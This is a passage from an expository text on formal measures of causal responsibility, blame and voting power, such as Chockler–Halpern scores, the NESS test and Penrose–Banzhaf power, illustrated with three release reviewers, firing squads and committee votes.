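| Votes only | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Log of how the majority came about | 1, 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Count that stops at the second approval | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

The 2004 score doubles for all three reviewers because an engineer added some log entries, although no vote or rule changed. The 2015 score stays at 1/2 except for C in the last model, where the change reflects how the process worked, since nobody counted C's approval.

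The degree of responsibility can, however, depend on which variables the model uses. Suppose nine friends stand ready behind Suzy, and each one's rock would hit if every earlier rock missed. If the model has a separate variable for each friend's hit, we must hold all nine at 0 before the bottle's shattering depends on Suzy's throw, so her degree of responsibility is 1/10. If the model has a single variable for "somebody else's rock hits", her degree is 1/2. In both cases, the same ten people would have had to hold back to save the bottle.

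Alechina and colleagues designed their method for team plans such as a highway upgrade, where one agent lays cables for the traffic signals and another then surfaces the road. If the project misses its deadline because only one agent failed to do its task, that failure scores 1. If both failed, each failure scores 1/2. If a plan needs n tasks and nobody performs any of them, each failure scores 1/n. They want to use the scores to decide whose failures to investigate first and whom to leave out when reassigning the work.

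### The cost of computing the scores

Finding the degree of responsibility means finding the smallest number of changes, k, in a suitable contingency. A model with n variables has roughly n possible answers, so a binary search needs about log₂ n questions of the form "Is there a suitable contingency with at most this many changes?" For a thousand variables, that is about ten questions, but each can be as hard as deciding whether something is a cause. Chockler and Halpern proved that this is essentially the best one can do in the worst case. In their notation, computing the 2004 score is complete for FP^Σ₂ᵖ[log n], where the bracket gives the number of questions and Σ₂ᵖ their difficulty. If every variable has only two values, the difficulty of each question drops to NP.

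Under the 2015 version of the definition, determining an agent's degree of responsibility can be harder than determining whether the agent was a cause. Deciding causation is in the complexity class D₁ᵖ, but Alechina and colleagues proved that determining the degree of responsibility is in general complete for the higher class Σ₂ᵖ.

Their team plans are easier to analyze because the equations contain no negation. Deciding whether something is a cause in such models takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only as a fixed power of the model's size, but computing the degrees of responsibility and blame is still NP-complete. If there is also only one way to meet the preconditions of each task, so that the plan has no backups, then causes and degrees of responsibility can both be computed in polynomial time. But a designer who wants safety will usually add backups, which can make degrees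 of responsibility hard to compute again.

### The degree of blame

So far we have assumed that whoever computes the score knows the model and the context. The agent may have known neither when it acted. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(s) × dr(s)

Here s ranges over the situations the agent thought possible before acting. Each situation consists of a causal model and a context, so the agent can be unsure about the facts and about how the world works. Pr(s) is the probability the agent assigned to s, and dr(s) is the degree of responsibility its act would have in s.

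Their standard example, from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle has live bullets and the other nine have blanks, but nobody knows which rifle has the live bullets. All ten fire, and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But each marksman thought there was a one in ten chance that his own rifle had the live bullets, so each has degree of blame 1/10.

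An agent can score 1 on one measure and 0 on the other. If the marksman with the live bullets was certain that he had blanks, his degree of responsibility is 1 and his degree of blame is 0. If another marksman had blanks but was certain that he had live bullets, his degree of responsibility is 0 and his degree of blame is 1. Only the marksman with the live bullets could have saved the prisoner by not firing, so in this example power matches the degree of responsibility, while the degree of blame depends on what each marksman believed.

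Chockler and Halpern also work out a degree of blame for Suzy, who considers four situations equally likely before she throws. If the bottle is already broken, her degree of responsibility is 0. If Billy throws extra hard and both rocks hit at once, it is 1/2. If her rock arrives first, or if Billy doesn't throw at all, it is 1. Her degree of blame is the average over the four situations, 5/8. If we rule out the contingency in which Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses, her degree of responsibility when her rock arrives first falls to 1/2, and so does her degree of blame.

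The same calculation works for reviewer A. Suppose again that B and C each approve nine releases in ten, independently, and that A knows this when it approves. With probability 0.81 both of the others approve, and A's degree of responsibility for the release is 1/2. With probability 0.18 exactly one of them approves, and A's degree of responsibility is 1. With probability 0.01 neither approves, and the release does not go out. A's degree of blame is therefore 0.405 + 0.18 = 0.585. Dahl's M for the same vote was 0.18, the probability that A would be pivotal. The difference comes entirely from the releases that both of the others approve, which add nothing to M because A's vote would have made no difference to them, but which each count as a half towards blame. If A had been certain that the others would approve, M would be 0 and A's degree of blame would still be 1/2. So although the degree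 of blame is an average over possibilities, as M is, it does not measure how much an agent expected to be able to change.

In court, what someone should have believed may matter more than what he did believe. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. If the doctor had no idea of the side effect, his degree of blame relative to his own beliefs is 0. A lawyer could reply that the side effect is well documented, so the doctor should have known of it and checked the patient's blood pressure. Relative to the beliefs he should have had, his degree of blame is high. Much the same applies to a reviewing agent that approves a faulty release without opening the test report. The definition does not specify which beliefs to use, and the choice can change the degree of blame from 0 to 1.

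One can also calculate blame from the beliefs that people hold after the event. A farmer, Joe, sprays his corn with insecticide, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs Glenn $300, so before anyone knows whether he will catch one, the spraying costs him an expected $30. If he does catch a cold, Joe's degree of blame is 1/3, because of every thirty people in Glenn's position who catch one, twenty would have caught it anyway and ten caught it only because of the spray. This suggests damages of $100. Chockler and Halpern note that the agent's beliefs beforehand, the beliefs it should have had, and its beliefs afterwards have each been relevant in different legal theories.

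Halpern hopes that blame can also help with the two polluting companies from the previous section. If it takes 80 kilograms to kill the fish, the company that dumped 60 is not a cause under the 2015 version, because the other company dumped 100. But suppose it thought the other company was equally likely to dump 100 kilograms or only 30. If the other company had dumped 30, the total would have been 90 kilograms, and the fish would have lived without the first company's 60. The first company's degree of blame is therefore 1/2. This fits the legal tendency to hold both companies liable, but it blames a company for deaths that, under the 2015 version, it did not cause.

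### The scores are not shares

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, so a degree of 1/2 does not mean half of the responsibility. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 election, 6 in the 6–5 election, and 3/2 for the three reviewers. The ten marksmen's degrees do add up to 1, but only because exactly one of them was a cause.

As a result, a lone decider and one voter among many can get the same score. Someone who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election and someone who votes with the majority in a 100–99 election both score 1, although ninety-nine others voted the same way as the second person. In the preprint of *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They mention that Halpern had begun working with I. Gilboa on another definition based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint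 result into shares that add up to the whole.

The law of damages does need shares, or at least a rule for who pays, but it does not follow degrees of responsibility. Suppose that Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit Ned's $100 bottle at the same moment and either would have broken it. Each has degree of responsibility 1/2, so perhaps each should pay $50. But under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. Chockler and Halpern also quote a standard principle that a defendant's responsibility does not shrink because someone else also wrongfully caused the injury. The degree of responsibility does shrink in such cases. In a team plan, an agent that neglects its task has degree 1 if everyone else does their part, but 1/10 if nine others neglect theirs too. No agent could then have saved the plan alone, but that is not a very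 attractive reason to go easy on all ten.

If Suzy's rock hits first, Billy's degree of responsibility is 0, but Chockler and Halpern think a court would probably hold him partly responsible.

### Only the shortest route counts

The number k is the smallest number of changes that would make the agent pivotal. It does not depend on how many different sets of changes would do this, or on how large each agent's contribution was.

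In an example from the preprint, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can bear 999 pounds, so it collapses. Chockler and Halpern feel that the person who dumped 900 pounds should bear more responsibility, and they propose giving each variable a weight. An agent's score is then the agent's weight divided by the sum of that weight and the weight of the lightest contingency that makes the agent pivotal. They put the unweighted scores at 1/2 each, but this seems to be a slip. The porch would have held if either load had been missing, so on their definition both people score 1. The weighted scores are also 1, because nothing else has to change to make either person pivotal. Weights separate the two people only when the outcome is overdetermined, meaning that either load would have been enough. If the porch could bear only 99 pounds, for example, the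 weighted scores would be 0.9 and 0.1.

Halpern gives a similar example with blocks of votes. One voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, and both support the winner. If each must cast all his votes for one candidate, the smaller voter can never change the outcome, so his degree of responsibility is 0. If the larger voter could have split his votes, for instance 4–4, the smaller voter becomes pivotal after that one change, and his degree of responsibility is 1/2. It would still be 1/2 if he had one vote and the other voter had a thousand.

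Halpern calls the definition "admittedly a naive" one and suggests some alternatives. One is to use 1/2ᵏ instead of 1/(k + 1), so that the score falls faster as more changes are needed to make the agent pivotal. This would lower each voter's score in the 11–0 election from 1/6 to 1/32. Another is to use the fraction of possible changes that would make the agent pivotal. The larger voter could have divided his 8 votes in eight other ways, and three of them (5–3, 4–4 and 3–5) would make the smaller voter pivotal, so the smaller voter would score 3/8. Halpern had not explored the other consequences of this approach.

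The definition in *Responsibility and Blame* does not count the ways an agent could become pivotal, and *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) criticizes it for this. When all three reviewers approve under majority rule, there are two ways to make A pivotal with one change, since either B or C could reject. Now suppose that there are only two reviewers, A and B, and that one approval is enough. When both approve, A is pivotal only if B rejects. A's degree of responsibility is 1/2 in both cases, though there are twice as many ways for its vote to matter in the first.

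Psychological studies suggest that people care about this difference. Halpern reports that Gerstenberg and Lagnado found some evidence in 2010 that people assign responsibility by something like Chockler and Halpern's method. In 2012, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado argued that people consider both how many changes would make someone's act pivotal and how many ways there are to reach such a situation. Halpern thinks that a small change to the definition could account for this, but that more experiments would be needed to tell whether the result was right for legal use. These findings suggest that closeness to being pivotal is only part of how people judge responsibility.

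Even if the score matched people's judgments perfectly, it would not measure power. People who judge responsibility look back at what someone did. The five losing voters in the 6–5 election score 0 for the victory, and nobody would hold them responsible for it, but each of their votes counted as much as the vote of anyone who scores 1.

### Intention and alternatives

Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions out of their definitions. A child who pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death. His degree of blame may well be 0, because he did not consider it possible that the gun would go off. The degree of blame therefore reflects intention a little, since nobody can intend a result he thinks impossible. But it doesn't distinguish someone who foresees a death and regrets it from someone who wants it. Chockler and Halpern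 say that drawing this distinction also requires modelling motives and preferences. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner later did this in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* by adding a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how much the agent values them.

They also left out of both scores how good the agent's alternatives were. Their example is President Truman, who was clearly partly responsible and partly to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether dropping the bombs was morally wrong also depends on what else he could have done and what would have followed. A reviewer that could reject a release only by shutting down a hospital's network would score the same 1/2 as one that could reject it without doing any harm.

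## Responsibility scores and voting power: the same count over different cases

Voters on the losing side of the 6–5 election had as much voting power as those on the winning side. Power indices measure voting power by counting how often a voter would be pivotal across all the ways people could vote under a rule. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility also depends on when a voter would be pivotal, but it starts from the vote that took place. Both measures are precisely defined for simple votes, so we can compare them numerically.

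### The Penrose–Banzhaf measure

L. S. Penrose in 1946 and John Banzhaf in 1965 proposed what is now one of the most common power indices. It defines a voter's power as the fraction of all possible combinations of yes and no votes in which that voter is pivotal. This equals the probability that the voter is pivotal if everyone votes by tossing a fair coin. We assume coin tosses to measure only the power the rule gives each voter, regardless of what anyone wants, not to predict how people will vote.

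Three reviewers can vote in eight ways. Under majority rule, A is pivotal in the four where B and C disagree, so A's power is 1/2. If a release needs all three approvals, A is pivotal only when B and C both approve, and its power falls to 1/4. But A's degree of responsibility for a release that all three approve rises from 1/2 to 1. This happens because the Penrose–Banzhaf measure combines a reviewer's ability to bring about a release with its ability to prevent one. Under unanimity, any reviewer can prevent a release, but it can bring one about only if both others agree.

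Many studies report each voter's share of the total instead of the fraction itself. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025), a paper on voting in the EU Council, describes this as the usual practice. For the three reviewers, the shares don't show how the rules differ, because each reviewer's share is 1/3 under any rule that treats them alike.

### The NESS test and the degree of causation

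Lawyers deal with overdetermination using the NESS test, which leads to almost the same count. Under this test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. That is, some of the things that actually happened were together enough for the outcome, and without the act they would not have been. The legal scholars Hart and Honoré stated the test in 1959, and Wright later gave it the form lawyers now use.

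Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, illustrate it with three walkers who find a jogger trapped under a tree trunk. Lifting the trunk takes two people, but all three lift it, so the case has the same structure as the release that all three reviewers approve. Each walker is a necessary member of a pair that is sufficient to lift the trunk, so all three are causes by the NESS test.

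To turn the test into a number, Braham and van Hees count the sufficient sets in which someone's act is necessary. They then divide by the sum of these counts over everyone:

degree of causation of i = (sufficient sets in which i's act is necessary) / (the same count, summed over all agents)

In the 3–0 vote, the sufficient sets are the three pairs of approvals and the set of all three. A's approval is necessary in two of the pairs and in no other sufficient set. The same is true of B's and C's, which makes six instances in total, so each has a degree of causation of 2/6, or 1/3. Unlike degrees of responsibility, these numbers are shares that sum to 1. Braham and van Hees mention Chockler and Halpern's score as an alternative, but object that it measures the extent to which there were other causes rather than how much of the outcome an act accounts for.

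Lawyers commonly use a stricter NESS test, which requires every element of the sufficient set to be necessary. For votes, both versions identify the same causes, but counting with the stricter one can give badly wrong scores. Suppose a committee of five passes a motion if member 1 votes for it, or if at least three of the other four do, and all five vote for it. Under the stricter test, member 1's vote counts in only one set, which contains that vote alone, while each of the other votes counts in three sets of three. Member 1 then gets 1/13 and each of the others 3/13, although member 1 could have passed the motion alone. Under the looser test, member 1's vote counts in every set that contains it and at most two of the other votes. There are 11 such sets, so member 1 gets 11/23 and each of the others 3/23. Braham and van Hees therefore use the looser test.

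They prove that the result is a generalised version of the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index, and quote Hobbes: "Power and cause are the same thing." To get the equation, they construct a voting game whose players are the acts that people performed, and in which a set of acts wins if those acts were sufficient for the actual outcome. After a 3–0 vote, this game has the same structure as the real rule. But if C rejects and the release goes out 2–1, the sufficient sets are those that contain both approvals. A and B then get 1/2 each and C gets 0, even though C's vote counts as much as the others' under the real rule. The proof therefore equates cause with the power of the performed acts to produce this outcome, not with the power the agents had before they voted.

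Another of Braham and van Hees's committees shows that a member with voting power may not be a cause of the outcome he votes for. The members have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, and a proposal needs 51. The members with 35 and 20 votes and one member with 15 vote for a harmful proposal. The vote of the member with 15 is not a cause, because the other two have enough votes together and neither could have passed the proposal with only his help. If another member with 15 votes had joined them, his vote would have been a cause, since 35 + 15 + 15 is enough and 35 + 15 is not. His Penrose–Banzhaf power is 3/16 in either case. Braham and van Hees think that he may still be to blame when his vote is not a cause, because only luck kept it from contributing.

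An agent that could not have prevented the outcome, like Suzy, can also have a positive degree of causation. Suppose one firm dumps two litres of a toxin into a river and another dumps half a litre, when one litre is enough to kill the fish. Braham and van Hees treat each half litre as a separate act. Any two of the five acts are enough to kill the fish, so the firms' shares are 4/5 and 1/5. The second firm has a positive share even though it could not have killed the fish alone or saved them. Braham and van Hees accept this, and leave open how to measure "what we can do, not just what we have done".

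### A larger vote with a smaller share

Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility*, responded to a preprint of *Degrees of Causation*. They accept the NESS test but object to making shares the basic measure. Their counterexample is the voting game

[11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1],

where a proposal needs 11 votes and the other numbers are the votes that each voter has. Everyone votes yes. There are 33 sets of voters that could pass the proposal. The largest voter is necessary in all 33, the second in 31, and each small voter in only one. These counts add up to 69, so the largest voter's degree of causation is 33/69 = 11/23, or about 0.478.

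Now the largest voter buys one small voter's only vote, which gives [11; 7, 5, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1]. Everyone votes yes again. Leaving out the voter with no votes, there are 17 winning sets, and the counts are 17, 15 and four 1s, which add up to 36. The largest voter's degree of causation is now 17/36, or about 0.472. By this measure, he contributed less to the proposal's success even though he cast more votes for it. In the river case, a firm that took over a smaller polluter and kept dumping both firms' toxin could end up paying a smaller fine.

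Felsenthal and Machover trace this to the total, which isn't a fixed amount for people to divide. The purchase made each remaining small voter necessary in one winning set out of 17 instead of one out of 33, and their gain reduced the largest voter's share. They propose an absolute measure instead, based on what the sociologist James Coleman called the power to prevent action. For someone who voted yes, it is

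(winning sets in which the voter is necessary) / (all winning sets).

A voter's score is the probability that he could have stopped the proposal, given that it passes and that all winning sets are equally likely. Anyone who voted no scores 0. The largest voter scores 1 both before and after the purchase, since nothing can pass without him. When three voters all vote yes under majority rule, each is necessary to two of the four winning sets, so each scores 1/2. If the rule requires unanimity, each scores 1. The degree of causation would be 1/3 in both cases, although under unanimity each voter could have stopped the proposal.

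The scores of 1/2 and 1 are also Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility for the same two votes. But the two measures don't agree under every rule. If one approval out of three is enough, and all three reviewers approve, A is necessary in one of seven winning sets, so it scores 1/7, but its degree of responsibility is 1/3. In the 11–0 election, each voter is necessary in 252 of 1,024 winning sets and scores about 0.25, but has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. The measures differ because Chockler and Halpern use the fewest vote changes needed to make a voter pivotal, while Felsenthal and Machover count how often the voter is pivotal.

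Braham and van Hees can avoid the paradox by treating the purchased vote as a separate act whose share its new owner adds to his own. The largest voter's share then rises from 33/69 to 34/69. But if we divide votes into units, as they divide the toxin into half litres, there are sixteen equal acts, and his share rises from 6/16 to 7/16. The last two fractions are just the proportions of the votes he holds before and after the purchase, and they would be the same for any quota. Power indices are useful because the proportion of votes someone holds can be a poor guide to power. In this case, the largest voter can block every proposal, which is not apparent from his proportion of the votes.

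Researchers still want shares for some purposes. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value, which gives each agent its average contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join. Braham and van Hees considered the Shapley value but decided against it because it requires scores to add up when two games are combined. They see no reason why causal contributions should add up when the combination changes what depends on what.

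### Is a "no" vote an act?

The absolute measure does not settle which votes to count. Suppose a proposal passes if A, B and at least one of C and D support it, or if A, E and F support it. Everyone votes yes except F. E's vote would have been necessary only if F had also voted yes, so did E contribute to the result?

Felsenthal and Machover suggest that E's responsibility depends on whether a "no" vote is an act or only a default. If voting no is as much an act as voting yes, then supposing that F had voted yes is no stranger than supposing that C had voted no, and E bears some responsibility, which they calculate as 5/17. If a "no" vote is only the absence of an act, then we should consider only sets of people who actually voted yes, and E bears none. They compare E's case to that of Giovanni, who dies after Ms Borgia serves him poisoned mushrooms and unpoisoned wine. Drinking the wine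 does not contribute to his death, although it would have if she had poisoned it.

The same problem came up in the case of the man who loaded a gun that nobody fired, and the two versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition disagree in the same way. In a model with only votes, E's vote is a cause under the 2001 version but not under the 2005 version. The 2005 version excludes it because any contingency that makes E pivotal requires F to vote yes, and the proposal fails if F goes back to voting no while the other changes stay in place.

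Felsenthal and Machover ultimately prefer to treat "no" as a default. Suppose A, B, E and F vote yes, and C and D vote no. E and F are each pivotal, but B's vote makes no difference because B needs C or D to vote yes too. Yet if we count over all possible votes, B scores 9/17 and E and F score 5/17 each. They think a voter who was in fact pivotal should never score less than one who was not, and treating "no" as a default guarantees this.

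The choice also determines how close the score is to a measure of power. If rejections are acts, every approver's score depends only on the rule. Reviewer A would score 1/2 whether the vote for release was 2–1 or 3–0, and the score would equal Coleman's power to prevent action, except that anyone who voted the other way would get 0. If rejections are defaults, A's score in the 2–1 vote is 1, because the release needed both approvals. Felsenthal and Machover support the default reading for the EU Council by pointing out that abstaining from a qualified-majority vote there has the same effect as voting no. A similar argument would apply to a release system that counted a reviewer's failure to answer as a rejection.

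### Averaging responsibility over all eight votes

For a 3–0 vote, and a 2–1 vote in which C rejects, the measures give the following numbers:

| Measure | 3–0: A, B and C each | 2–1: A and B each | 2–1: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose–Banzhaf power | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility for the release | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Degree of causation | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Absolute measure, with rejection as a default | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

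When C changes its vote from approval to rejection, A's and B's responsibility doubles, but nobody's power changes.

This comparison is a little unfair because the power measure averages over possible votes, while the others describe a single vote. We can average the degree of responsibility too, by treating all eight possible votes as equally likely and assigning A its degree of responsibility for the outcome of each, whether or not the release went out.

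- In two of the votes, all three reviewers agree, so A scores 1/2.
- In four, A agrees with exactly one other reviewer and is already pivotal, so A scores 1.
- In two, B and C outvote A, so A scores 0.

A's average responsibility is (2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 0)/8 = 5/8. A is pivotal in four of the eight votes, so its power is 4/8, or 1/2. The gap of 1/8 comes entirely from the two unanimous votes, where the outcome is overdetermined, so A is not pivotal but still has responsibility 1/2.

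*A Unifying Formal Approach to Importance Values in Boolean Functions* (Harder, Jantsch and colleagues, 2023) defines this kind of average for any function with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no result. It calls the average "blame" because it equals Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame when all combinations of inputs are equally likely. The definition also allows different amounts of credit for being k changes away from pivotal. If the credit is 1/(k + 1), the result is the average degree of responsibility. If there is full credit when k is 0 and none otherwise, so that overdetermined outcomes earn no credit, the result is the probability of being pivotal, which is the Penrose–Banzhaf measure of voting power.

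The gap between the two measures is small for the reviewers, but it grows with the number of voters. With eleven voters and majority rule, the average degree of responsibility is about 0.40 and the probability of being pivotal is about 0.25. The gap also grows when voters tend to agree, as in the earlier case where A's degree of blame was 0.585 and its chance of being pivotal was 0.18. An agent that almost always votes with a large majority can therefore have some responsibility for nearly every outcome but hardly any power over it.

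In a model with only votes, anyone who knows A's degree of responsibility in all eight cases can calculate A's power by counting the cases where that degree is 1. The score for the vote that took place isn't enough on its own.

### Votes that influence other votes

So far, we have changed one vote while holding the others fixed. Beisbart and Bovens (2009), in *How to make a difference*, consider a committee of three in which A is an opinion leader and B copies A's vote. All three vote no. If we change only A's vote, the motion still fails, so A is not pivotal. But if A had voted yes, B would have done the same and the motion would have passed.

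They therefore measure power with a causal model. On a single occasion, a voter has power 1 if intervening to change their vote, and letting that change affect other votes, would have changed the outcome, and 0 if not. This is the but-for test. Here A has power 1, and B and C have 0. The measure becomes a fraction when we don't know how B would have reacted. Suppose that, before the vote, the probability was 0.2 that B would copy A and 0.4 that B would vote no regardless. B's "no" is compatible with both, so the estimate of A's power is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3.

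To measure power over many occasions, they average over the votes that might occur. Suppose A and B are each equally likely to vote yes or no but agree nine times in ten because of A's influence, and C votes independently by a fair coin toss. If A votes yes, the motion passes with probability 0.95, since it fails only when B and C both vote no. If A votes no, it passes with probability 0.05. A's power is the difference, 0.9, whereas the probability that A's vote is pivotal with the other votes held fixed is only 0.5. C's power is 0.1, because C is pivotal only when A and B disagree.

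Beisbart and Bovens's measure credits voters for influencing other votes but not for following them, so Dahl's chameleon gains nothing by copying the majority. They show that for any voter who influences no other vote, the measure equals the probability of being pivotal, even if the votes are correlated for other reasons. Our reviewers can't see one another's verdicts, so for them it adds nothing to the older measure.

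Bovens and Beisbart (2011), in *Measuring voting power for dependent voters through causal models*, propose a related measure that they describe as an average treatment effect, medical researchers' term for the average difference a drug makes. It reduces to Banzhaf's measure when votes are independent and equally likely to go either way. In the example above, the motion passes with probability 0.95 if A votes yes and 0.05 if A votes no, so the difference is again 0.9. The measure is essentially Dahl's M, applied to the outcome and calculated from interventions. It can disagree with the 2009 measure when people react against a leader. If B and C always do the opposite of A, the difference in probabilities is −1, but the 2009 measure gives A a power of 1, because A would change every outcome by voting the other way.

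In this approach, a causal model improves a measure of power without replacing it. The model shows what would follow from each vote, and the measure still covers votes that nobody has cast.

### Credit for votes that were not needed

Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, draw more on causation. They think it is wrong to count only pivotal votes. In their view, all three voters in a 3–0 vote helped cause the result by exercising power, so a measure of power should give them some credit.

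Their recursive measure gives a pivotal voter a score of 1 and a voter on the losing side 0. If a voter is on the winning side but not pivotal, we switch one supporter of the outcome to the other side, in each way that preserves the outcome, and average the voter's scores in the resulting votes. We repeat this step for any resulting vote in which the voter is still on the winning side but not pivotal. A 3–0 vote leads to three 2–1 votes. A is pivotal in two of them and on the losing side in the third, so A's score, or "partial efficacy", is 2/3. A voter's power is the average of these scores over all possible votes. For each reviewer it is (2 × 2/3 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 0)/8 = 2/3, compared with 5/8 for average responsibility and 1/2 for the chance of being pivotal.

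With equally weighted votes, the efficacy of a vote on the winning side is the number of votes needed divided by the number cast for that side. In the 11–0 election it is 6/11, while the degree of responsibility is only 1/6. Abizadeh and Vetta also prove that, if all votes are equally likely, a voter who annexes someone else's vote never loses power. In Felsenthal and Machover's example, such a voter did lose power as measured by the degree of causation.

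But it isn't clear that expected efficacy is a kind of power. Suppose B and C are certain to approve a release. A can't affect the release, yet approving has an efficacy of 2/3. This may be a reasonable estimate of how much A's approval would contribute, but it doesn't measure anything that A could bring about or prevent.

Abizadeh has used the measure to explain what is wrong when the same minority loses every vote. In his view, members of a persistent majority have the "power of numbers", because others are disposed to vote with them, and so each has more power than a member of the minority. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, reply with an example in which 2,000,001 white voters always vote yes and 1,000,000 black voters always vote no in plebiscites on white supremacy. No voter is ever pivotal. A white voter's yes has partial efficacy, but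 a black voter's yes would have almost exactly the same efficacy (about 0.75 for both, by the formula above), because she too would be joining the winning side. A no vote from either has an efficacy of 0.

The white voter counts as more powerful only if we suppose that, had he voted no, the other white voters would have done so too. He has no influence over them, so this requires a different history in which something changed all their minds. Philosophers call such reasoning "backtracking", and Ingham and Kolodny show that it is a poor guide to power. For example, if Jones prays for rain only on mornings when the newspaper forecasts it, backtracking lets us say that if he had not prayed, rain would not have been forecast and it would probably have stayed dry. That would give him power over the weather. Causal models avoid this mistake because an intervention on his praying changes neither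 the forecast nor the weather.

Without backtracking, the recursive measure can even assign more power to a minority voter than to a majority voter. In another of their examples, voter 1 is a minority of one and voters 2 to 5 are the majority, but voters 2 and 3 side with voter 1 in a fraction p of the votes. If p is 0.2, voter 1 loses four votes in five. Suppose she supports a proposal that voter 5 opposes. Her expected efficacy is 0.2 for voting yes and 0.68 for voting no, while voter 5's figures are 0.15 and 0.6. So voter 1 has more power than voter 5 by the recursive measure, as she does whenever p is between 3/23 and 1/2.

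These arguments count against treating the presence of like-minded voters as a power of one's own, but not against the recursive measure as an account of how much each vote contributed. Ingham and Kolodny suggest that the minority's complaint may instead be about groups. The white voters together can decide every plebiscite and the black voters together can decide none, even if no individual white voter has appreciably more power than any individual black voter.

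## Responsibility for what agents could have prevented

The white voters hold the power to decide every plebiscite as a group, and several computer scientists have built measures of responsibility that start from such group powers. They first work out which groups could guarantee that an outcome does not happen, and then how much each agent matters to those groups.

### Groups that can preclude an outcome

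Yazdanpanah and Dastani, in *Quantified Group Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems*, start from preclusive power. A group has preclusive power over an outcome if its members have a joint action that prevents the outcome whatever everyone else does. Such a group is fully responsible for the outcome, with a degree of 1. Any other group C gets a "structural degree" for what it could contribute:

degree of C = the largest value of |C ∩ G| / |G|

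Here G ranges over the minimal groups with preclusive power, meaning those that would lose that power if any member left. The degree is therefore the largest fraction of such a group that C could supply.

Two of our three reviewers must reject a release to stop it. Reviewer A is half of the pair A and B, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and the pair's is 1. If a release needed all three approvals, each reviewer could stop it alone and would have a degree of 1. If one approval were enough, all three would have to reject the release to stop it, and each would have a degree of 1/3.

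Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the same degrees for a release that all three reviewers approve. But Yazdanpanah and Dastani's measure applies before anyone votes, so C's degree is 1/2 even if it later votes to reject. Their measure also separates two abilities that the Penrose–Banzhaf measure combines. When approval must be unanimous, each reviewer has a degree of 1 for precluding a release but only 1/3 for precluding a decision against release.

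Yazdanpanah and Dastani's example is a congress of five Democrats, three Republicans and two Greens. Each party votes as a bloc, and a bill needs six votes. The Democrats can block it alone, and the Republicans and Greens can block it together, so the Republicans' degree of responsibility is 3/5 and the Greens' is 2/5. They think this is right because a campaign with limited money should prefer to spend it on the Republicans. That isn't very convincing, since the Republicans can't block anything without the Greens either. If we count each party as one agent, the Republicans and Greens each have a degree of 1/2.

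They add a "functional degree" for groups that may acquire preclusive power later, defined as 1/(l + 1), where l is the smallest number of steps before the group could have that power. If a war needs the approval of the congress and then of the president, the president's functional degree is 1/2 while the congress is voting, because he is one step away. He can already decide to refuse whatever the congress does, which would prevent the war, but he scores only 1/2 because this definition of preclusive power covers a single round of actions. Giving him full credit requires strategies, or policies, which are rules for acting in every situation an agent may meet.

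### Blame for what a group could have prevented

Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, use the same power to look back at what happened. On their definition, a group is blamable for an outcome if:

- the outcome happened, and
- the group had a strategy that would have prevented it, whatever everyone else did.

Their games last one round, so a strategy is a joint action. Their example comes from a real case in which a four-year-old accidentally shot his cousin with a gun that her grandfather had not locked away. If the grandfather hides the gun, she lives, and if he leaves it out, she may live or die. He is blamable because hiding the gun would have guaranteed that she lived, even though leaving it out did not guarantee her death.

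After a 3–0 vote for the release, each pair of reviewers is blamable, but no single reviewer is. After a 2–1 vote in which C rejects, A's approval is a but-for cause of the release, but A is still not blamable alone. A's rejection would have stopped the release only because C also rejected, and A could not have stopped it if B and C had both approved. The pair of A and C is blamable, even though C voted against the release, because together they could have stopped it however B voted.

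This follows from Naumov and Tao's Fairness axiom. If a group is blamable for an outcome on one occasion, it is blamable every time that outcome happens, whatever its members did. So the definition requires only that the outcome happened and that the group had the power to preclude it. This is an odd account of blame, but it works well for identifying who was in a position to stop the release.

Agents shouldn't bear much responsibility for failing to use a strategy they had no way of finding, such as entering the secret code that would have defused Bob's bomb. One can exclude such cases by requiring a single strategy that would have prevented the outcome in every situation the agent can't tell apart from the actual one. Bob faces one such situation for each possible code, and no code works in all of them.

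In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018), Naumov and Tao extended their logic to games in which agents have imperfect information. In *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (2019), they considered cases where one group knows how another group could prevent something. In their example, a man named Poddar killed a woman named Tatiana. Her parents could have saved her by taking her on vacation that October, but they did not know this. The university knew enough about Poddar's state of mind to estimate when he might attack, so it knew how her parents could save her. Ordinary blameworthiness is the special case in which the same group has both the knowledge and the ability.

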